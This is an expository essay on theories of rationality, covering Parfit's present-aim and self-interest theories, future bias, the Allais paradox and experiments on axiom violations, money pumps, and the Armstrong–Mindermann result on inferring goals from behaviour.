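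This explains well why people who care about their futures should not reconsider the question whenever they are tempted, but it gives someone who really doesn't care no reason to do the same. Shemmer accepts this, because he thinks future reasons have authority only for some people, some of the time. He therefore rejects the first step of the agony argument.

### Must people care about their own futures?

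The dispute about the smoker involves three standards of rationality that are easy to confuse. On the *present-aim theory*, people should do what best serves their present aims. On a second theory, they should do what best serves all the desires they will have over their lives. On the *self-interest theory*, they should do what would make their lives go best for them. Parfit discusses all three in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The table applies them to the smoker, the scholar, and a medical researcher who will always care more about finding a cure than about her own well-being.

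| Person | Present aims | Desires over a whole life | The person's own good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker who will later want to be healthy | No reason to stop | Reason to stop | Reason to stop |
| Scholar who will later want only money | No reason to start saving | Reason to start saving | Reason to save only if wealth would be good for him |
| Researcher whose work makes her life worse | Should continue | Should continue | Should stop |

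Only the present-aim theory, in its simplest form, is a relative standard. Korsgaard has argued that egoism, the view that reason requires people to pursue their own greatest good, is a rationalist doctrine. The instrumental principle doesn't require people to make their long-term good an end, or to put it ahead of what they want today. Hume saw this when he allowed that people can prefer their own lesser good without going against reason. So someone who calls the smoker irrational for harming herself cannot dismiss other absolute standards simply because they don't depend on what people want.

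Parfit argues that the self-interest theory is unstable because it treats time and persons differently. Its defender tells the smoker that a pain matters just as much if it comes later, and a believer in impartiality can add that it matters just as much if it is someone else's. If the defender replies, "But that pain won't be mine", the smoker can say, "And the later pain isn't mine now". If it can be rational to give special weight to oneself, perhaps it can also be rational to give it to the present, as the present-aim theory allows. If neither deserves special weight, the result is impartiality.

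Sobel's principle faces a similar charge, which he traces to Nagel, because it requires people to care about their future concerns but not about other people's. Sobel answers that reasons belong to persons, and persons last through time, so the smoker's later concerns are as much hers as her present ones, while a stranger's are not. Shemmer's birthday example is a good reply, since something can be hers without calling for a response from her today.

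In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) gives the self-interest theorist a simpler defence. Parfit gives rational importance to pain but not to the smell of eucalyptus, and offers no argument for the difference. Self-interest theorists may likewise find it obvious that the boundary between people matters and the boundary between times does not. If Adams is right, Parfit has shown that the theory depends on an intuition, but not that the intuition is wrong.

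Parfit thought that most people had believed the self-interest theory for more than two millennia. He rejected it in favour of the *critical* present-aim theory, which *Parfit's P* describes as a family of views, several of which he did not rule out. A critical theory can count some aims as irrational and others as rationally required, so it is no longer a purely relative standard. It can count the Tuesday man's preference as irrational without requiring the researcher to put her own well-being first.

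The three theories also differ over impatience. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagines Proximus, who knows all the facts and thinks clearly but cares more about the near future simply because it is nearer. The self-interest theory implies that Proximus is irrational whenever he accepts a greater pain later to avoid a smaller one now, but the simple present-aim theory doesn't. If we condemn him because timing never matters in itself, we may also have to condemn a much more common attitude.

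### Preferring pain to be over

Suppose a patient wakes up in hospital with amnesia. A nurse tells her that either she had a painful four-hour operation yesterday or she will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would hope that they had already had the longer operation, even though their lives would then contain three more hours of pain. This example, also Parfit's, is awkward for the self-interest theory, according to which only the total amount of pain in her life should matter to her.

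*On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty, 2011) shows that preferring past pain to future pain can harm a patient who also dislikes risk. The preference seems harmless because nobody can move a pain into the past. But Dougherty's patient will accept slightly more pain on average if this brings the best and worst outcomes closer together.

On Monday she has an even chance of getting either of two courses of surgery. The early course is a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a one-hour operation on Thursday. The late course is a three-hour operation on Thursday. All the operations are equally painful, and each causes several days of amnesia.

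On Monday the hospital offers her a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is having the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is having the late one. On Wednesday it offers her a second pill, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is having the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes if she is having the late one. Suppose for simplicity that by Wednesday she does not mind Tuesday's pain at all.

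| Minutes of pain | Early course | Late course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead on Monday, no pill | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Ahead on Monday, with Monday's pill | 271 | 211 | 60 |
| Ahead on Wednesday, Monday's pill only | 31 | 211 | 180 |
| Ahead on Wednesday, both pills | 61 | 181 | 120 |
| Total for the week, both pills | 301 | 181 | 120 |

She takes Monday's pill because it halves the difference between the outcomes and adds only a minute of pain on average. She takes Wednesday's pill because it reduces the difference in the pain still ahead without adding to the average. Whichever course she is having, she ends up with a minute more pain than if she had refused both pills. She takes both even if she knows the plan in advance, because on each day she prefers to take that day's pill whether or not she takes the other.

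Dougherty sees four possible responses. We could accept that a rational person can lose out in this way, reject her dislike of risk, reject her preference for pain to be over, or reject only the combination of the two. He hesitantly rejects the preference for pain to be over. The patient endorses her conflicting preferences and is the same person throughout, so he thinks she ought to act as a single agent.

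*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* defends the view that only the combination of the patient's two attitudes is irrational. Similarly, circular preferences are irrational together, even though each might be fine alone. The view seems right, because the patient's loss does not show which attitude is at fault. Dougherty thought it would look ad hoc without an explanation of why the two attitudes conflict, but rejecting just one of them needs a justification too.

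Dougherty's *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015) gives an argument that doesn't involve risk. In the example, Victoria values fifty minutes of past pleasure as much as ten minutes of future pleasure. She goes to a restaurant where customers pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Before a meal that will give her fifty minutes of pleasure, she is willing to pay $50, but afterwards she thinks it is worth only $10.

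Dougherty argues that she should settle on one price, based on how pleasant the meal is. But if a minute of pleasure is worth $1 to her both before and after the meal, transitivity requires her to be indifferent between a past minute and a future one, and she is not indifferent. Anyone defending her bias has to say that the price may change or that transitivity does not hold here. A changing price is odd, but it is not obviously more irrational than wanting pain to be over.

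### What the intuitions can prove

Most people find it obvious that it doesn't matter whether a pain falls on a Tuesday, and nearly as obvious that it matters whether the pain is over. Both judgements concern a pain's timing rather than its severity. The best reason Dougherty can find for preferring past pain is that "it would be over and done with", which only restates the preference. He admits that his conclusion is highly counterintuitive and that he cannot explain why so many people would be wrong.

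Dougherty summarises some explanations David Brink has suggested for the bias. Anticipating pain is itself unpleasant, and evolution may have given people the bias whether or not it is rational. Brink also thought it suspicious that the bias seems to cover only pleasure and pain, and not other people's experiences when those people are far away. Later experiments weaken this last point. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, a 2021 study by Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton, found the bias in preferences about other kinds of events and about other people.

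Humeans explain Parfit's intuition about agony in a similar way. Shemmer reports Street's view that almost everyone wants to avoid future agony, so people find it hard to imagine someone who doesn't and overgeneralise from their own case. Sobel reports Parfit's explanation of where Humeans go wrong, which is that many philosophers have confused what gives people reasons with what motivates them. Neither explanation settles the matter. People might want to avoid agony because they recognise that it is bad, and a philosopher who connects reasons with motivation may have an argument for doing so.

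Dougherty hopes that several arguments together will weaken the intuition that it is rational to prefer pain to be over. He does not expect any single argument to settle the question, because people can reasonably be more confident in the intuition than in an argument's premises. Comparing an intuition with the premises of the arguments against it also supports Parfit's first step. Those arguments mostly come from theories that limit reasons to present desires, and it is more plausible that the smoker has a reason to avoid agony than that those theories are true.

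Sobel can accept this and still trace all reasons to people's own likes, dislikes and desires, because the smoker will hate her agony when it comes. But Ronnie may never mind that he let a stranger drown, and Caligula may enjoy his victims' pain for the rest of his life. Parfit needs cases like these to show that some reasons do not depend on what the agent ever cares about, but people's intuitions about them are more divided.

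## When do experiments show that people are irrational?

When experimenters call people irrational, they usually mean that people's choices or judgements break a rule of consistency. They rarely mean that people have monstrous goals, like Caligula's. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls that consistency rules and the maximising of expected utility became the foundation of economics during the Cold War. In the 1970s psychologists challenged this theory by showing how often people depart from it, but they still treated it as a universal norm.

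An experimenter needs a standard to judge a choice irrational. If the rules of consistency bind everyone, whatever they want, then breaking one is irrational. On the relative view, the standard must be one that the subject accepts or that her own goals commit her to. If she breaks a rule she never accepted and loses nothing she cares about, a Humean has no grounds for criticising her. So the experimenter needs to know what she accepts, and her choices may not reveal it.

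### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of the theory, and in 1952 he tried it on Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris. In the version Savage later published, you draw one of 100 tickets. You choose between options A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
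| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. With A they are sure of half a million dollars, and they don't want to risk leaving with nothing. In the second choice they will probably win nothing anyway, so they accept a 10 per cent chance instead of 11 per cent for a prize five times as large.

Each answer seems sensible, but no utility function over money fits both. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $500,000 has a utility of 1, and winning $2,500,000 has a utility of *v*.

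- A has an expected utility of 1, and B has 0.10*v* + 0.89. Anyone who prefers A must have a *v* below 1.1.
- C has an expected utility of 0.11, and D has 0.10*v*. Anyone who prefers D must have a *v* above 1.1.

Caution about money can't explain the pair, because a cautious person just has a lower *v*, and no value of *v* works.

The table shows where the conflict comes from. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If you cover the column for those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a close relative of the independence axiom, people should ignore any outcome that their options share. Someone who follows it and takes A must also take C.

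Savage himself first chose A and D. After setting out the options by ticket number, he changed his second answer to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) argue that Broome's doubts about whether people can reason their way to consistency don't apply to this reasoning. But Savage had built his theory on the principle he used to correct himself, so although his change of mind is good evidence that he had made a mistake by his own standards, it is poor evidence that anyone else has.

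Someone who still chooses A and D can say that the table leaves out regret. If you choose B and draw ticket 1, you get nothing when you could have been sure of half a million. Suppose that outcome has a utility of −2 for you, because you would never forgive yourself, and that *v* is 1.2. The expected utility of B is then (0.01 × −2) + (0.10 × 1.2) + (0.89 × 1) = 0.99, which is less than A's utility of 1, so you should choose A. D has an expected utility of 0.12 and C has 0.11, so you should choose D.

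Maurice avoided the charge of irrationality in the same way, by counting staying at home as a different outcome when he had turned down the mountains. This defense is fair only if you really do mind missing a sure thing, and an experimenter who sees only the answers A and D can't tell whether you do.

### Arguing with the subjects

The obvious remedy is to explain the rule to people and see whether they change their answers. In 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed calling a choice irrational for a person if they would want to change it after understanding the analysis.

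In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 subjects a version of the Allais choices, showed them an argument for the answers they had not given, and asked them to choose again. The violations of Savage's independence principle persisted. Many economists concluded that people who violate the principle do so deliberately, although the sample was small and no real money was at stake.

In 2023 two economists at the University of Osnabrück published a larger version with 147 subjects, each of whom actually received the prize from one of their 32 choices. At first 60 subjects broke the sure-thing principle and 87 obeyed it. The 60 then read Savage's argument, and the 87 read Allais's. Afterwards, 32 of the 60 obeyed the principle and 33 of the 87 broke it, so the number of violators rose only from 60 to 61.

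The kind of violation did change. At the start, the violators were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern (the safer option first, then the riskier one) and its reverse. By the end, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. More than half of the subjects who began with the reverse pattern switched to consistent answers, compared with fewer than half of those who began with Allais's. The researchers knew of no argument for the reverse pattern. People seem to have been more willing to drop the violation that was harder to defend, as we would expect if they were looking for mistakes by their own standards.

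The experiment supports the view that breaking the principle can be deliberate. The standard many of these people held is less clear, since 65 of the 147 changed sides after reading a short argument. A person who would accept whichever argument the experimenter shows them may have no settled view.

### Letting people choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow before testing whether they followed them. Their main experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and covered six axioms about lotteries. Two were transitivity and independence, which von Neumann and Morgenstern also used. The other four were:

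- **Dominance:** choose the lottery that gives you a better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- **Irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A when only A and B are on offer.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with something else in both should not change your choice. (The Allais choices are a test of this.)
- **Consistency:** if you choose A over B once, always choose A over B.

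Subjects saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. The decision could affect their pay. Suppose a subject accepted transitivity and the experimenters drew that decision for payment. She would then choose between lotteries A and B, and between B and C. If she chose A over B and B over C, she would automatically play A rather than C. If she had rejected the rule, she would choose between A and C herself.

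People might accept any rule an experimenter offers, to please the experimenter or save effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore included the opposite of every axiom, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Subjects accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent.

The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because earlier subjects had often broken the axioms in similar choices. Wanting to follow an axiom did not make subjects more likely to follow it. They broke the axioms they had accepted in 30 per cent of the relevant choices and the ones they had rejected in 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

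Finally, subjects saw each case in which their choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both, or do neither. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent.

| Axiom | Accepted it (%) | Accepted its opposite (%) | Of those who accepted it, broke it at least once (%) | Violations they corrected by changing their choices (%) |
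|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90 | 9 | 85 | 29 |
| Consistency | 85 | 5 | 46 | 79 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 11 | 43 | 66 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 12 | 38 | 78 |
| Independence | 83 | 14 | 75 | 34 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 15 | 24 | 55 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47 per cent as mistaken choices, since the subjects revised them. This is the sort of evidence the relative view requires, because the subjects accepted the standard, failed to meet it, and corrected their choices when they noticed. The researchers don't claim that most violations outside the laboratory are also mistakes, as they chose their lotteries to produce violations.

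The 37 per cent are harder to interpret. These people said they wanted to follow a rule and then knowingly let their violation stand, so they seem to have failed by their own standard. But some were probably tired. Subjects left 31 per cent of conflicts alone the first time they met one for a given axiom and 40 per cent the last time, though this difference too could be chance. Others may have thought the rule good enough to rely on for lotteries they hadn't seen but wanted to make an exception for one they had, which is coherent.

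### Which violations do people take back?

The overall figure is 47 per cent, but the axioms differ greatly. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine began *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026) at a "replication games" event in Grenoble, where researchers check published work. They reproduced all of Nielsen and Rehbeck's main figures from the original data, then reanalysed it one axiom at a time, using a method that kept people with many violations from counting for more than others.

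They asked whether people who break a real axiom are more likely to change their choices to fit it than people who break its opposite. They found that this was so for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, but found no reliable difference for the other four axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, which had 500 participants and tested only independence, had a similar result. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent.

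Finding no difference between a rule and its opposite is weak evidence when hardly anyone accepted the opposite. There were only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency and eight with the opposite of branch independence. Subjects corrected 79 per cent of their violations of consistency, so it would be rash to conclude that they didn't see these violations as errors.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Those who had accepted the axiom and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. This confirms the original result, but the effect is much smaller, and people left most violations of even this simple rule uncorrected. Many participants may also have been confused or hurrying, because 78 per cent accepted the axiom and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so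 at least 29 per cent accepted both.

The researchers offer two explanations for the differences between axioms. One is that people reject independence as a standard, as Slovic and Tversky's results suggest. The other is that people break dominance, independence and branch independence without noticing, and so without rejecting them, because these axioms involve mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. The second explanation fits better with the fact that 83 per cent of the laboratory subjects had accepted independence when they saw it as a diagram.

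Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck's. They tested four of the axioms on students in Bonn, using lotteries chosen to give people a reason to break them. In one problem, both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first adds a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only a 38 per cent chance. The first is better by the dominance rule. But a single random number determines both payouts, and whenever the second lottery pays €30, the first pays nothing. A person who dreads the regret of missing the €30 that way might sensibly take the second.

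Herweg and colleagues call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the subject ends up accepting the axiom and making choices that fit it, and intentional if the subject ends up not accepting the axiom and still violating it. In their main group of 237 subjects, about a quarter of the 948 subject-axiom pairs clearly fit one of these categories. Of those, 70 per cent were intentional.

The next table shows both sets of results. Its last two columns give the share of clear violations in the Bonn experiment that were mistakes, first for all subjects and then for those who had accepted the axiom at the start.

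| Axiom | Corrected more often than its opposite, according to Bayle and colleagues | Mistakes in Herweg and colleagues, everyone (%) | Mistakes in Herweg and colleagues, those who first accepted the axiom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Yes | not tested | not tested |
| Transitivity | Yes | 27 | 57 |
| Consistency | No clear difference | 25 | 55 |
| Dominance | No clear difference | 55 | 87 |
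| Independence | No clear difference | not tested | not tested |
| Branch independence | No clear difference | 9 | 38 |

Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had accepted an axiom and broken it. This excludes people who rejected the axiom from the start and acted accordingly, who are the most likely to have violated it intentionally. When Herweg and colleagues excluded such people from their data, the share of mistakes rose by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

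The figure of 70 per cent, which includes everyone, is probably too high, just as Nielsen and Rehbeck's method probably makes intentional violations look too rare. About seven in ten of the violations classed as intentional in that figure came from people who had turned the axiom down at the start and never adopted it. Turning it down showed only that they preferred to choose for themselves. Some of them may have rejected the axiom, but others may simply have wanted to make their own decisions. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for her.

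The experiments also used the same names for different tests. In Ohio, "consistency" meant giving the same answer to the same question twice. In Bonn, it meant treating two lotteries alike if they gave the same chances of the same prizes, even if the lotteries paid out on different numbers. A person who cares about regret has a reason to break the Bonn rule but not the Ohio one. The Ohio subjects corrected most of their violations.

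How often people violate dominance depends heavily on how the lotteries are presented. In Bonn, 52 per cent of the main group violated it at least once. When the researchers showed the same lotteries to another 112 people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, as plain lists of prizes and chances, nobody did. The plain lists made it easy to see which lottery was better, but they also hid the reason for regret, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered. Still, almost no one wants a worse chance of the same money unless something else is at stake, and the Bonn subjects were more willing to call violations of dominance mistakes than violations of any other axiom.

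### Correction or deference?

A subject who changes an answer may have recognised a mistake, or may think the experimenter knows best. Each of these experiments included some safeguard against subjects deferring to the experimenter.

Nielsen and Rehbeck used rules that were the opposite of the axioms to test whether subjects were merely obeying. If they were, they should have obeyed silly rules as readily as sensible ones. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they changed their choices 79 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the opposite rules. The researchers also thought that people would feel less pressure from a rule they had chosen themselves than from an expert's argument.

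This rules out blind obedience, but people can defer selectively. A student who doesn't understand independence may still guess that an economist would approve of it. The online results give this suspicion some support. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36 per cent against 17). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27 against 30). If people revised because they understood the axiom, we might have expected the higher scorers to show the stronger shift towards it.

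A third possibility is that some people switch because they could hardly decide between the two lotteries and are glad of a rule to settle the matter. They would be neither deferring to the experimenter nor discovering that they had preferred the other lottery all along. One participant said in a questionnaire afterwards that the choices that broke the rule were the ones they had found hardest, and that they ended up switching them all back.

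The Osnabrück experiment guarded against deference by testing arguments on both sides. Of the people who read Savage's argument, 53 per cent switched to the position it supported, compared with 36 per cent for Allais's, so people weren't simply doing whatever the text suggested. They may still have been influenced by a mixture of deference and persuasion. A related experiment at the same university provides better evidence, because some subjects read both arguments and so had no single recommendation to follow. They were as likely to switch as subjects who read only the argument against their first answers.

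Herweg and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure on subjects to accept the axioms. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules and left out their silly opposites, which might have made the axioms look good by comparison. They also showed people all of their choices, including those that already fitted the axioms. Subjects accepted the axioms only 61 per cent of the time, against about 85 per cent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. The drop suggests that the earlier setting had encouraged acceptance, although Herweg and colleagues also described the axioms in more exact and more difficult terms.

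Even an experiment that completely ruled out deference would not settle the philosophical dispute. If a person understands the sure-thing principle, rejects it, and keeps choosing A and D, a Humean should stop calling her irrational. Someone who thinks the principle binds everyone can still say that she is irrational and doesn't know it, as Parfit would say of the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. Other people's agreement with her is evidence against that claim only if they agree because they see something true about the choice.

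### Does inconsistency cost people anything?

A Humean could try to show that inconsistent people are irrational without asking them which axioms they accept. If inconsistency regularly leaves people with less of what they want, it is a fault by their own standards, whether or not they know the axioms. The money pump argument was meant to show in theory that inconsistency has this effect.

In their 2016 review, *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig found no real victims of the money pump. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which inconsistency had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate in their beliefs. Respondents named ten studies, but Arkes and his colleagues thought only one was worth a closer look, and it involved hypothetical bets.

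The most informative evidence comes from *preference reversals*. In a classic example, one bet gives you a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses you $1. Another gives you an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses you $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the first but put a higher price on the second.

A trader could exploit this. Suppose you value the first bet at $3 and the second at $5, but would rather play the first. The trader sells you the second bet for $5, swaps it for the first, and then buys the first back for $3, leaving you with no bet and $2 less than you started with.

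Out of more than 1,000 articles on the subject, Arkes and colleagues found only four that tested whether people lose money in this way. In these experiments people lost money at first, but most soon learned to avoid it. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33 per cent to below 5 per cent after nine rounds of such trades. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

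Arkes and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency does little lasting harm. It also supports the other side, because people stopped reversing their preferences when the reversals were costing them money, which means they were correcting a fault by their own standards. Most of us never meet a trader who exploits us systematically, which may explain why our inconsistencies cost us so little. But that luck doesn't make them rational, just as the man who sat singing on his windowsill while the hotel burned would have been no less irrational if the fire brigade had happened to save him.

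The reviewers admit that few researchers have looked for harm from inconsistency, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that there is none. They cite one experiment, with more than 800 participants, in which people who were inconsistent over time and violated expected utility theory earned more than those who were consistent. This shows that consistency doesn't guarantee success on a particular set of tasks, but not that inconsistency caused anyone to earn more.

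In another study often cited in this debate, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, to estimate how common prostate cancer is and how accurate a screening test for it is. Arkes and colleagues report that the consistency of a person's estimates was not correlated with how closely they matched the scientific evidence. Berg and colleagues found no sign that inconsistent beliefs led to losses, but they also found that the men's beliefs did not explain whether they had taken the test. If beliefs did not affect what the men did, inconsistent beliefs could hardly have harmed them.

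The study better supports a more modest point, that consistency and accuracy are different things. Arkes and colleagues give the example of beliefs about HIV. A minister who is 99 per cent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1 per cent chance that it does, is consistent. In South Africa, a government that held a similar view delayed treatment, which led to some 330,000 deaths, according to one estimate. A minister who gave a 99.9 per cent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't would be inconsistent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, but would have made far better policy.

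Arkes and colleagues would therefore judge decisions mainly by how well they work in a person's surroundings, using measures such as health, wealth and the accuracy of beliefs. Most people care more about these things than about obeying an axiom. But the experimenter still has to know the subject's goals. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty will score badly on wealth, and an experimenter who counts that against him is judging him by a goal he has given up.

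## Can behaviour show whether someone reasons badly or wants something else?

An observer who doesn't know that a monk has renounced wealth may take his poverty for bad planning. Observers can try to avoid this mistake by inferring people's goals from what they do. But an observer who assumes that people always do what they most want will never judge anyone's action irrational by the relative standard, because everyone will seem to be serving their strongest desire.

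### If people always do what they most want

Korsgaard objected to Humeans who believe both that people do whatever they expect will best satisfy their desires and that doing so is rational. If both beliefs are true, every action is rational.

Her example, which Sinhababu discusses, is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has the facts right, and he admits that he would gain more from living longer than from avoiding the injections. He seems irrational, but a Humean who holds both views has to say that he did what he most wanted and was rational to do it.

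Sinhababu replies that the two views should measure desires differently. What people do depends on how strongly each desire moves them at the moment of acting, while what it is rational for them to do depends on the lasting strength of their desires, which stays the same as their surroundings change. These strengths can differ because, as Hume noticed, a desire moves people more when they picture its object vividly, and they picture near things more vividly than distant ones. Howard can imagine the needle in detail but has only a faint idea of being sixty.

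This gives Humeans an account of weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgement about what to do. Suppose a man's lasting desire to give up smoking has a strength of 10 and his desire to smoke a strength of 6. In a smoky bar, the smell doubles the force of his desire to smoke to 12, so he lights a cigarette. He has no more reason to smoke there than when he is out jogging, and by Sinhababu's standard he acts irrationally. His lasting desire to give up also explains why he usually stays away from such bars.

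Korsgaard objects that following what one "really wants" goes beyond means and ends. Sinhababu answers that the Humean view of rationality does not require the rational act to be the one a person performs. But Humeans who give this answer can no longer use the premise that reasons must motivate to argue that reasons come from desires, since the strongest motive and the best reason may differ. Sinhababu is willing to give up that argument, as Schroeder was.

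The reply shows that a Humean can allow for irrational action, but it may not cover Howard. Perhaps he dreads needles just as much at home as in the clinic. If so, avoiding them may be what he most wants by Sinhababu's measure, even though he agrees that a long life is the greater good. To find out, an observer would have to measure the lasting strength of his desires.

### Reading goals off choices

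Economists often infer desires from choices. In the theory of *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson set out in the 1940s, a shopper who buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money shows that she prefers apples. If she buys pears the next day at the same prices, no single strict ranking fits both purchases. An observer can still defend her by supposing that her tastes have changed, that she likes variety, or, as with Maurice's holidays, that the options were not really the same.

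If there are no limits on which goals an observer can attribute to people, any behaviour can be made to look rational, because the observer can always say that people wanted to do exactly what they did. Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, imagines someone who has washed their hands a dozen times in a row and is washing them again, though their skin is cracked and painful. If intentional acts always reveal a person's strongest motive, then this person most wanted to wash their hands a thirteenth time.

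The method is a real test only if the observer assumes limits on what people may want or how they may choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) provides such a test for people who weigh the benefits of a good decision against the effort of gathering information. To pass, their choices in several situations must satisfy a list of inequalities. Even if they pass, the observer learns only a range of goals and levels of effort that would explain the choices.

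Sometimes, though, the right response to wasteful behaviour is to look for another goal. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes experiments that Chu and Schulz ran with four- and five-year-olds. In one, a box of stickers was on the floor at the end of a spiral of tape and coloured dots. Children told to fetch the stickers all walked straight to the box, but most children invited to play followed the spiral. In another, children who had to fetch a pencil from a wall usually took one within easy reach, but those invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a higher one.

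Following the spiral is an inefficient way to get stickers, but it makes sense if the children are playing a game about spirals. Gershman calls the efficient pursuit of goals that people set for themselves *conditional rationality*. Adults also pursue such goals when they try to break odd records, like the man who visited 46,495 pubs. There is some evidence that the children had this second goal, because children of the same age went straight to the stickers when that was the task. The detour was therefore probably not due to a failure to see the shorter route.

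### Many goals for the same behaviour

The experimenters could change the children's task and watch their behaviour change. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn in general from behaviour alone. Their paper concerns AI systems that would learn what people want by watching them, but the argument also applies to human observers.

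A person's *policy* is what they would do in every possible situation. Their *reward function* is how much they value each act in each situation. Their *planner* is whatever turns those values into acts, including all their biases and mistakes. An observer knows the policy and wants to work out the reward function and the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner follows the policy whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goals. More observation would not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

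Suppose an observer knows only that Howard refuses his injections. At least three explanations fit:

| Value to Howard of refusing | Value to Howard of the injections | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option he values more | Refuses |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the option he values less | Refuses |
| 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever he values | Refuses |

In the first row, Howard wants to refuse the injections and plans well. In the second, he wants them and plans perversely. If a doctor then offers him a pill that works as well as the injections, and he takes it, his choices still fit two explanations. The more natural one is that he wants to live and hates needles. The other is that he craves the pain of needles, would quite like to die young, and always picks what he wants less.

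That second story is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule it out by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing a sensible explanation only requires a minus sign in front of the values and another in front of the planner, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.

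Some silly explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. An observer could say that Howard values nothing and just behaves as he does, or that he values exactly the acts he performs. Either explanation needs little beyond a description of his behaviour, which any correct explanation must generate anyway. A sensible explanation must also specify his biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

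Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. Their results also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew which explanation was sensible.

### What would settle it?

People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the gap between behaviour and goals to Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

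In Howard's case, it helps to assume that people usually choose what they value more when a choice is simple and they know the facts. This rules out the perverse planner and the one that ignores his values. It doesn't show whether refusing the injections is a mistake, since Howard might have weighed the needle against his later life and preferred to refuse. To judge that, the observer needs a further assumption, such as that the choices people make calmly and well in advance reflect their goals better than those they make in front of a needle. Sinhababu's distinction between lasting and momentary desires relies on a similar assumption.

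An observer could also look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand whose opponent is betting very confidently. She calls (matches his bet). She may want to win money and be calling because her cards are strong. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and be calling because his confidence suggests that his hand is better. Examining her reasoning would distinguish the two explanations, but only if the observer knew which of her brain states represented the cards and which represented his confidence.

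Later researchers have mostly tried to find out which assumptions are good enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) explores learning people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such approach, which starts by assuming that people are close to rational and then adjusts the assumed planner to fit their behaviour.
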